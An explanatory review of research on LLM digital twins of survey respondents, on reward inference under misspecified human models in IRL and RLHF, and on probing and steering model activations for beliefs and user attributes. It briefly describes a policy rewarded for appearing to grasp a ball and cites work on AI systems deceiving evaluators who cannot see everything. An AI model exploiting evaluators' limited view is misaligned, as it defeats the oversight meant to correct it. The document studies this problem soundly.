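Both sets of twins answered questions from well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the underlying language models' training data. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues therefore invited the people in Twin-2K-500 back for 19 more studies, many with new material. These studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it answer the new questions as that person.

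| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The language model achieved 88 per cent of the improvement over random answers without any information about the person. Giving it hundreds of the person's earlier answers did not make it significantly more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts.

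The correlation did improve, meaning that people who gave higher answers to a question were more likely to have twins who also gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve without a gain in accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics both answer 3, while twins built from full data answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but the twins built from full data show which person feels less in control.

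The extra data helped somewhat, mostly with ranking people. But a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people on a typical question.

The twins' average answer differed from the real people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would give about as good an estimate. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or strong political views.

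For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Peng and colleagues see this as a failure to treat people as individuals, and note that the twins' answers were closer to those of the demographics-only twins than to those of the real people. But even a perfect predictor would show some of this pattern, because people's answers contain unpredictable random variation. The best predictions therefore vary less than the answers and tend to resemble one another. The low correlation is better evidence that the twins capture little about each individual.

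Changing the language model did not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation they got was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results with data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households for decades. They built twins of 500 people and tested them on 183 withheld questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' study. The withheld questions came from the same survey as the twins' data, which covers matters like employment, family and household equipment. Someone's answers about their job may make it easy to predict their working hours, but they are little help in predicting whether that person would share a news article. The two studies' results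 probably differ mainly because Kinzinger and Hartmann's test questions were more like the ones used to build the twins.

The size of a correlation also depends on how it is calculated. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues did, but Park's team compared answers across questions for each person. A model that only predicts higher ratings for things most people like will do well on that measure for almost everyone.

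### Could twins replace some of the people in a study?

Wang and colleagues tested whether researchers could use twins to supplement a sample with too few participants. They used 12 classic experiments from Twin-2K-500. In each, people saw one of two versions of a problem, and the researchers compared the groups. The twins were created with a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini.

In the framing experiment, the twins seemed to reproduce the average effect fairly well, but their answers carried practically no information about which people were more willing to gamble. People tend to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses rather than gains. The difference between the groups who saw each description was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins. But among people who saw the same description, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003.

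That correlation determines how many participants the twins can replace. If it is ρ, even an unlimited number of twins can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most a fraction ρ². The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028, which would reduce the number of participants needed by less than a tenth of one per cent. The highest was 0.26, equivalent to recruiting about 7 per cent more people. To make up for a 10 per cent shortfall in participants, ρ would have to exceed √0.1, or about 0.32, and no experiment reached that. The experiment with the highest correlation also had the average effect in the wrong direction.

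The twins' data may have had little to do with these problems, so Wang and colleagues added a study using newer models and a task where a person's party is plainly relevant: Democrats and Republicans guessed how the other party viewed them. GPT-5.4 predicted individuals best, with an average correlation of 0.22, but the greatest possible saving in participants was still only 6.9 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B came closest to the average results, but missed them by 15.8 points when the true gaps were between 24 and 38 points. Neither model was accurate enough to replace many participants.

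### Low error without personal knowledge

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested whether language models could fill in a personality questionnaire for 125 Facebook users after reading their posts. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. This doesn't show that GPT-4 learned anything from the posts, because two much smaller models, Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, had an error of 0.47 without reading any.

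A random draw is an easy baseline to beat. For a bell-shaped distribution, its average error is about 41 per cent larger than that of always guessing the mean, so a model can beat this baseline by predicting a typical score for everyone.

Di Cursi and colleagues split GPT-4's results by how open the users were. Its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will look accurate on average but be badly wrong about users who aren't. The users' posts improved predictions in some cases, most clearly GPT-4's predictions of agreeableness.

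All four models are old, and 125 people is a small sample, so these error rates may not apply to current systems. The method is still useful because it shows whether a model is accurate about unusual people or only typical ones.

### Are the models' people too rational?

Liu and colleagues titled their paper *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, and digital twins provide newer evidence for that general claim. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to give the right answer to factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong, and they chose the mathematically sounder option more often than those people did.

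Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave the Twin-2K-500 experiments to six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. They checked 16 effects that had appeared in the human sample, most of them well-known errors of judgement. The models reproduced between 5 and 11.

In one task, people repeatedly predict which of two outcomes will occur. If one comes up 70 per cent of the time, the best strategy is to predict it every time, but many people predict it only about 70 per cent of the time. All six models chose the best strategy, compared with 30 per cent of people. Another experiment tests whether an arbitrary number influences people's estimates of how many countries there are in Africa. Three of the models gave the correct figure, 54, in 93 per cent of cases or more, so the arbitrary number could hardly affect them. The models had data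 about a person who presumably didn't know the answer, but they used their own knowledge. A model makes a similar error in false-belief tests when it attributes the reader's knowledge to a character who lacks it.

AI models of people can be too rational, but they can also exaggerate human errors. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman and often judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. In Wang and colleagues' data, the twins showed this effect more than twice as strongly as people did. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly favoured the default option in a classic experiment on defaults, but not in a new one. The models seem to reproduce a human error when they recognise the experiment from the psychology literature, and otherwise tend to give the sensible answer. A good score on famous biases is therefore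 weak evidence that a model can predict human mistakes in an unfamiliar situation. A system that doesn't anticipate these mistakes can also misjudge people's goals by taking a mistake for a preference.

### Training assistants makes them worse at predicting people

One possible cause is post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. A base model learns only to continue text, including text that contains people's mistakes, whereas post-training favours correct answers.

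Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured the effect with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments. It contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of

−ln P(the response the person gave),

where P is the probability the model assigned to that response. Lower is better, and a model that is confidently wrong pays a heavy penalty.

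Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Post-training worsened predictions by an average of 0.11 standard deviations in models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 in reasoning models. These effects are small, but the effect of instruction training grew over successive generations of Qwen, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even as the base models improved. The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Training a model to reason correctly could plausibly override what it had learned about people's reasoning errors.

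Overconfidence cannot be the only reason post-trained models predict human choices less accurately than base models. Because human choices are noisy, a model that is too confident can do worse even if its most probable answer matches people's as often as the base model's does. But Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models' most probable answers matched people's less often.

Adding facts about each participant to the prompt, including age, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnoses, made almost no difference to prediction (−0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations). But the transcript also contains the person's earlier choices in the same session, and twenty rounds of someone's gambling may predict their next bet better than their age does. The result therefore doesn't show that personal facts would be useless without those earlier choices.

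### Centaur

If training on correct answers makes models worse at predicting people, training on people's actual choices might make them better. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

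The researchers withheld the data from 10 per cent of participants for testing. Centaur's negative log-likelihood on this data was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choices people actually made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur predicted choices more accurately than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

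Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, another had three options instead of the two in similar tasks, and a third tested logical reasoning, which the training data did not cover.

In these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from what that person had done so far. Binz and colleagues also had it play on its own, so that each choice depended on its earlier ones and errors could build up, as they can in closed-loop driving tests. In a gambling task, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In another task, it reproduced both people's average behavior and the range of strategies they used.

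### Ignoring the instructions

Centaur could predict choices well without using the task description. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where it had done best. In one, people learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens, and press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, removed everything except the sequence of key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* wrongly reports this order as an instruction to choose option A.

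A model that followed the order should have stopped predicting people's choices correctly. Centaur's predictions got worse, but they still beat the specialised psychological models on all four tasks. Even when given only the key presses, Centaur beat those models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical patterns in the responses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

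The result with the key presses alone is strong evidence that patterns in those presses contribute a lot to Centaur's score. The result with the order to output J is harder to interpret, because Centaur was trained to predict participants, not to follow instructions, and the rest of the transcript still showed the participant pressing other keys. Anyone trying to predict that participant would soon conclude that he was ignoring the order, and would be right to disregard it when predicting his next key press.

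Centaur's creators had not responded to Live Science's questions about the criticism when it published its article. Their later work with Psych-201 is relevant to the charge that Centaur merely overfitted its training data. On new tasks from that collection, Centaur predicted people better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. It must therefore have learned something that applies to other experiments, though this could include general habits such as repeating the last choice.

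Other critics object to treating Centaur as a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, explains why good predictions can't settle this. Someone who refuses a bet may dislike risk, fear losses more than they value gains, or not have paid attention to the prize, and a model can predict the refusal without distinguishing between these causes.

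Researchers could distinguish them by making the same change to the task for people. For example, they could tell human participants in the garden task always to press J, and show Centaur the new instructions before anyone has pressed a key. Most people would presumably comply. If Centaur still predicted that they would choose between trees, it would be wrong about the people, not just failing to obey an order.

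## How far do errors about people distort what an AI infers they want?

Reward inference means working back from people's choices to the goals that would explain them. When the evidence is a sequence of actions, researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. Its output is a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who only wants a machine to copy someone's skill may not care whether these numbers are accurate. Their accuracy matters a great deal if the machine is meant to give people what they want.

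The inference requires an assumption about how people choose. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing option a grows exponentially with its value V(a):

P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / Σ_b e^(βV(b)).

The sum covers all the person's options, and β is the rationality parameter. If the person has two options, one worth 2 and the other worth 1, they pick the better one 50 per cent of the time when β is 0, 73 per cent when β is 1 and 95 per cent when β is 3.

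This formula allows only for random mistakes, with worse mistakes being less likely. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know the exact value of every option. The formula also implies that the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available, which *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) calls a strong assumption even for people. Suppose half of all commuters drive and the other half split evenly between a red bus and an otherwise identical blue one. A system using the formula would infer that driving is worth more than taking a bus, although commuters may value them equally.

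### Reading a short-sighted person as rational

Suppose Ana can walk to a coffee kiosk three minutes away or a canteen six minutes away. Coffee is worth 1 to her and lunch at the canteen is worth 4. But she plans only four minutes ahead, so she doesn't consider the canteen and goes to the kiosk. An AI system watching her knows what coffee is worth to her, and thinks it equally likely that lunch is worth 4 or 0. It assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1:

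- If lunch is worth 4, the probability that she chooses the kiosk is e¹/(e¹ + e⁴), or 5 per cent.
- If lunch is worth 0, it is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or 73 per cent.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that lunch is worth 4 drops from 50 to 6 per cent. After three such walks it is 0.03 per cent, even though lunch really is worth 4 to Ana. Assuming that she is more error-prone only slows the drop. With β = 0.1, the probability is 45 per cent after one walk and 1.5 per cent after twenty. A system with a correct model of how far ahead she plans would have stayed at 50 per cent until it observed her starting from somewhere closer to the canteen.

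*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a similar case on a five-by-five grid of ice, with two rewards worth between 0 and 4 points and a hole that deducts 10. A simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the nearer reward because the other is out of range. A Boltzmann-rational person would do this only if the nearer reward were worth at least nearly as much as the other, so a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality misjudges what the person wants. The study used only simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer.

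In one study, when an AI treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences about what the person wanted could be worse than its initial guess. The AI often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength.

A bias can even make people's preferences easier to infer if the system models it correctly. In a simulated merging task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they valued, so the system could learn almost nothing about their preferences from watching them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half of the system's uncertainty about their preferences.

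### When a small error becomes a large one

Nobody will have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it might not. Suppose someone sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1 and prefers low settings, but has a very strong bias toward one tiny range near 1. If the range is narrow enough, she will rarely choose a setting in it, and a model that ignores this bias will predict her almost perfectly. But if the system happens to see only the times she does choose a setting in that range, it will conclude that she likes high settings.

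Hong and colleagues prove that, for any assumed model of a person and any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They consider this unlikely in practice, because her deviation from the model has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions, and those actions have to be untypical of her.

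They also prove a more encouraging result. If θ is the true reward parameter, θ̂ the inferred one and D the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, then on average

(θ̂ − θ)² ≤ 2D/c.

The constant c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between possible rewards. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the bound on the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

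This result assumes that a single reward fits the data best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which implies that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

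In simulations, researchers found that the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. The simulated people were short-sighted, underestimated how often they would slip, misjudged a spacecraft's thrusters or were still learning to fly it. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A system that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land, but its estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its model more like the players.

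The human test is only partly realistic. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the ten players and treated this network as the true human. They improved the system's model of the human by mixing in more of the same network, which reduces every error at once, whereas real progress in psychology might correct one bias and leave another. The system also had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

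*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that even a tiny mistake about how much someone discounts the future can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The paper's measure of this error is zero only if two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate object to measuring the distance between the reward numbers instead, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

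A small error about a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Suppose we add a bonus for entering each state and subtract it on leaving, adjusted for the discount rate. These changes cancel out over time, so they don't affect what the person does, and the system can't determine from her behaviour whether they are part of her reward. If the system has the discount rate slightly wrong, the changes no longer cancel exactly. The remainder is proportional to the size of the bonus, which can be as large as we like.

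A wrong value of β does no harm if the rest of the model is right, because choices depend only on the product βV. The system infers all the values on the wrong scale but in the right order.

Both results are correct, and they differ mostly because of what the system is allowed to infer. If it is given that the person is trying to land on a pad and only has to infer where, it can't infer elaborate bonuses, and the gradual errors described by Hong and colleagues are more realistic to expect. If it has to infer everything the person cares about, Skalse and Abate's result means that a nearly correct model of the person doesn't guarantee an accurate inference. They suggest limiting the possible rewards, but the true reward then has to be among them. In either case, an ordinary, sizeable bias like Ana's, which misleads the system in the same direction every time, is probably a more common danger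 than a tiny quirk.

### Options the person never had

The sum in the Boltzmann formula covers the options the person had, and a system can be wrong about those too. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet next to it will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

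The researchers simulated such errors in grids containing lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different set. The table shows how much worse the robot did than one that knew the real options. A negative figure means the robot with the wrong set did better.

| The robot's assumption | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
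|---|---|---|
| Too few options | yes | 0.04 |
| Too many options | yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | yes | −0.001 |
| Too many options | no | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | no | 2.059 |

The second row swaps the person's set and the robot's set from the first row. If the person would choose the same route from either set, this swap turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is then zero, provided each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

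In the last row, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one case, the person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model left out the worse route and included several shorter ones with less lava that she couldn't actually take. Her choice was the worst of the routes in the model, so the robot concluded that she preferred long routes through lava. Such failures were rare. The median loss in this row was zero, but the largest was 24.7.

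Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. This wouldn't help with the peanuts, because the robot's list already includes everything the shopper noticed. She took the only packet she noticed, which is still the worst on the list.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases

It might seem that a system could avoid all these errors by learning people's biases and goals together, from enough observations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it can't do this without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R), and many combinations produce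 the same result. Ana's walks to the kiosk are consistent with at least four:

- She prefers lunch but is short-sighted.
- She prefers coffee and is rational.
- She wants nothing in particular and walks to the kiosk out of habit.
- She dislikes coffee and always does what she likes least.

Watching a person in more places would rule out particular versions of each explanation of her behavior, but every explanation can be extended to fit whatever she does. Even a system that predicted all her actions could therefore be completely wrong about what she wants.

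Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, doesn't help an AI infer what people want. "She wants exactly what she does" is among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour, whereas a realistic account of human biases is long and complicated. Reversing both the goal and the planner makes a description barely longer, so the opposite of the true goal is about as simple as the true one. The argument is partly informal, since simplicity depends on the language of the description and nobody has defined a "realistic" account of human biases.

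People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and that an AI system would need some of them too. One such assumption is Boltzmann rationality with a positive β, which means that people tend to choose what they like. The system has to assume that β is positive because, in a single choice, reversing the signs of β and of all the values leaves every probability unchanged.

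### What has changed in the training of language models

Reward inference is now a standard part of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that explains their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model,

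P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B))),

which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. Developers typically use one value of β for everyone and every question. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 look for something better than this single allowance for random error.

People want different things, which can distort what an AI infers from their choices. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when something hidden affects people's preferences, a model trained on their choices ranks answers by how often people choose them over others, not by their average value. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer answer A by 1 point and 40 per cent prefer B by 10. If they always choose the answer they prefer, A gets the higher score, although B is worth more on average. *From RLHF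 to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify the types of annotators, which requires rankings of at least three answers.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate β for each comparison. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison counts less when that probability is higher. The test used questions designed to trigger known biases, with three biased labels for every correct one. The model answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time before this training, about 2 per cent after training with a fixed β, and 67.6 per cent after training with the adjustable β. No fixed value worked, because a fixed β gives every label the same weight and most of the labels were wrong.

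The labels were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles real annotators. The method also depends heavily on the judge. Compared with a fixed β, it raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time. The researchers also used some examples with known answers to correct the judge and tune the method, but many real preferences have no known correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides which preferences to discount. That risk is greater if the judge, like other language models, overestimates how rational people are.

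Annotators can also be wrong about what they are judging. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting such feedback as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. The system would then learn that people like grasping rather than the appearance of it. They prove that this recovers the person's values if the system knows what the person believes in each case and those beliefs cover enough different combinations of features. They suggest using large pre-trained models to represent the beliefs, but haven't tested this. An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), tried a similar correction in four toy problems where the evaluator couldn't see everything.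 The correction led to the best policy in three of them, where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the feedback was still compatible with more than one reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed how people give feedback so that it better fits the system's assumption. People comparing two clips of a driving game might prefer the one that scores more points or the one with better decisions, and a system that assumes the wrong criterion will misinterpret their choices. Training people to use a particular criterion worked well, while rewording the question worked only in some cases. But for one of the criteria, training on one task had no effect when people were tested on another, possibly because the participants were tired. The choice of criterion matters less for most current language-model training, in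 which people judge single answers, than for long tasks with many steps.

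## What can be read from a system's internal activations about its view of others?

Watching what people do can't settle what they want. With an artificial network, researchers can observe behavior and also train probes on the network's activations. If a probe can predict another agent's belief from the activations, they contain information about that belief. But the network may not have inferred the belief, since the wording of the input might already reveal it, and the network may not use the information when it answers.

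### Training and testing a probe

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of characters' beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows each version. The researchers labeled each statement separately for whether it is true and whether Noor believes it.

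| Version | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

They ran the model on each story and statement and recorded the activations at the end of the text. These came from the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. If x is the list of numbers from one head, the probe for that head calculates

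P(Noor believes the statement) = σ(w·x + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the probe gives the correct labels as high a probability as possible. The network itself doesn't change. The researchers then tested each probe on examples it hadn't trained on, because a probe can memorise the ones it has. They trained another set of probes in the same way to predict whether the statement was true.

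Many attention heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most were no better than chance at indicating what the character believed, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many heads in a model that processes video also indicated the main character's belief.

The result for the character's belief is more informative than the result for what is true. In Noor's story, the true statement always names the milk mentioned last, so a network could identify it by matching words. Noor's belief is harder to identify this way because she believes each statement in one version of the story and rejects it in the other. The network has to combine what the statement claims with whether she saw the swap.

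### Steering along a probe's direction

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. A probe's weights define a direction, and shifting the activations in that direction makes the probe more confident in its label. They shifted the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes while the model answered questions about what characters believe. One direction, from a probe trained on both labels at once, represented "the character believes this, but it is false".

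| Shift applied to Mistral | Correct when the character sees the change | Correct when the character misses it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| "This is false" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "The character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The random shift made almost no difference, so merely disturbing the activations doesn't explain the improvement. The last column, the share of stories with both versions correct, matters most because a shift that made the model treat every character as mistaken would raise the second column and lower the first. A second model, DeepSeek-7B, showed roughly this pattern. Its accuracy rose from 47 to 74 per cent for characters who missed the change and fell from 73 to 63 per cent for those who saw it, while the share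 of stories with both versions correct rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. The evidence that steering improved reasoning about beliefs therefore comes mainly from Mistral.

Shifting Mistral's activations along only the direction for the character's belief had no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal about the truth overwhelmed the change. The direction may also be good for reading the belief but bad for steering the model. A probe may give weight to activations that carry no information about the belief but help cancel out irrelevant variation, and changing those need not change the answer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, from the plain difference between the average activations for the two labels to a direction that corrects for such variation.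 In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were nearer the plain difference than those that worked best for probing. A failure to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the information. Interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run into another, can test more specific hypotheses about how the network uses it.

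### Model size, training and wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, gave the same kind of stories to 12 models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families. Even in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, a probe could identify whether a statement was true with 95 per cent accuracy. Probes for the character's belief did better in larger models, reaching about 80 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 but only about 60 per cent in a Pythia model of similar size. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap to training, since Llama 2 learned from nearly seven times as much text. Llama 2 also came out after the stories did, so they could have been in its training data, but Pythia's training text is public and doesn't contain them.

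Further training as a chat assistant improved the probes' accuracy by up to 29 per cent in the smaller models, but made little difference in the largest. Binz and colleagues found that such training makes models worse at predicting real people's choices. These findings are compatible because the stories have a logically correct answer, and people often don't choose logically.

The researchers also changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect a reader's judgement, such as adding ten random tokens or a belief statement from an unrelated story. Some of these changes made the probes for characters' beliefs less accurate. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), notes that the probes are also sensitive to changes that ought to help, such as stating the character's initial belief outright.

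A probe on a large model can have more than 16,000 adjustable numbers, enough to find patterns in noise. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore trained some probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these did no better than chance. They also compressed the activations to a few dimensions before training, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. These controls make it unlikely that the probes were fitting noise. They don't rule out that the probes predicted the labels from the wording of the stories, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with the wording too.

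### A chatbot's view of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to test whether Llama 2 Chat represents a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They lacked real conversations with these labels, so they instructed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat to generate conversations that showed such attributes, such as the user's gender. After the user's last message they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activations at the end of this added text. The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate on conversations withheld from training.

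For steering, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's message. They asked the chatbot 30 questions per attribute while steering it towards opposite kinds of user. GPT-4 matched the replies to the intended users for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions. When the researchers set a user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had previously offered some. The first set of probes read the attributes slightly more accurately but steered less well, with success rates of 80 to 93 per cent.

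In a live test with 19 people, a dashboard showed users what the first set of probes read from the chatbot's activations. After six turns of conversation, the readings were right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college" would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time, because all the participants had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women. The comparison is a little harsh, since the chatbot had no information about who had signed up, but the 78 per cent doesn't show that it inferred much about its users from what they wrote. Averaged over all turns, the readings were more accurate for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

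Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which a probe was wrong about a user but apparently right about the chatbot's view of that user. One man complained that the system identified him as a woman and kept suggesting dresses. The chatbot's suggestions matched the probe's reading. A designer who wants to catch a chatbot's mistakes needs a probe that is accurate about the model's view of the user, even when that view is wrong.

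### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is what the whole input could predict. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe is judged by how much of it it recovers:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

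A probe that scores 0.6 recovers nothing if the floor is also 0.6. If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.9, the same score recovers two-thirds of the range between them.

Garg calculated the baseline for Chen and colleagues' conversations by training a classifier on short sequences of words and letters, without using a language model.

| Attribute | Floor (word and letter patterns) | Probes for reading | Probes for steering |
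|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

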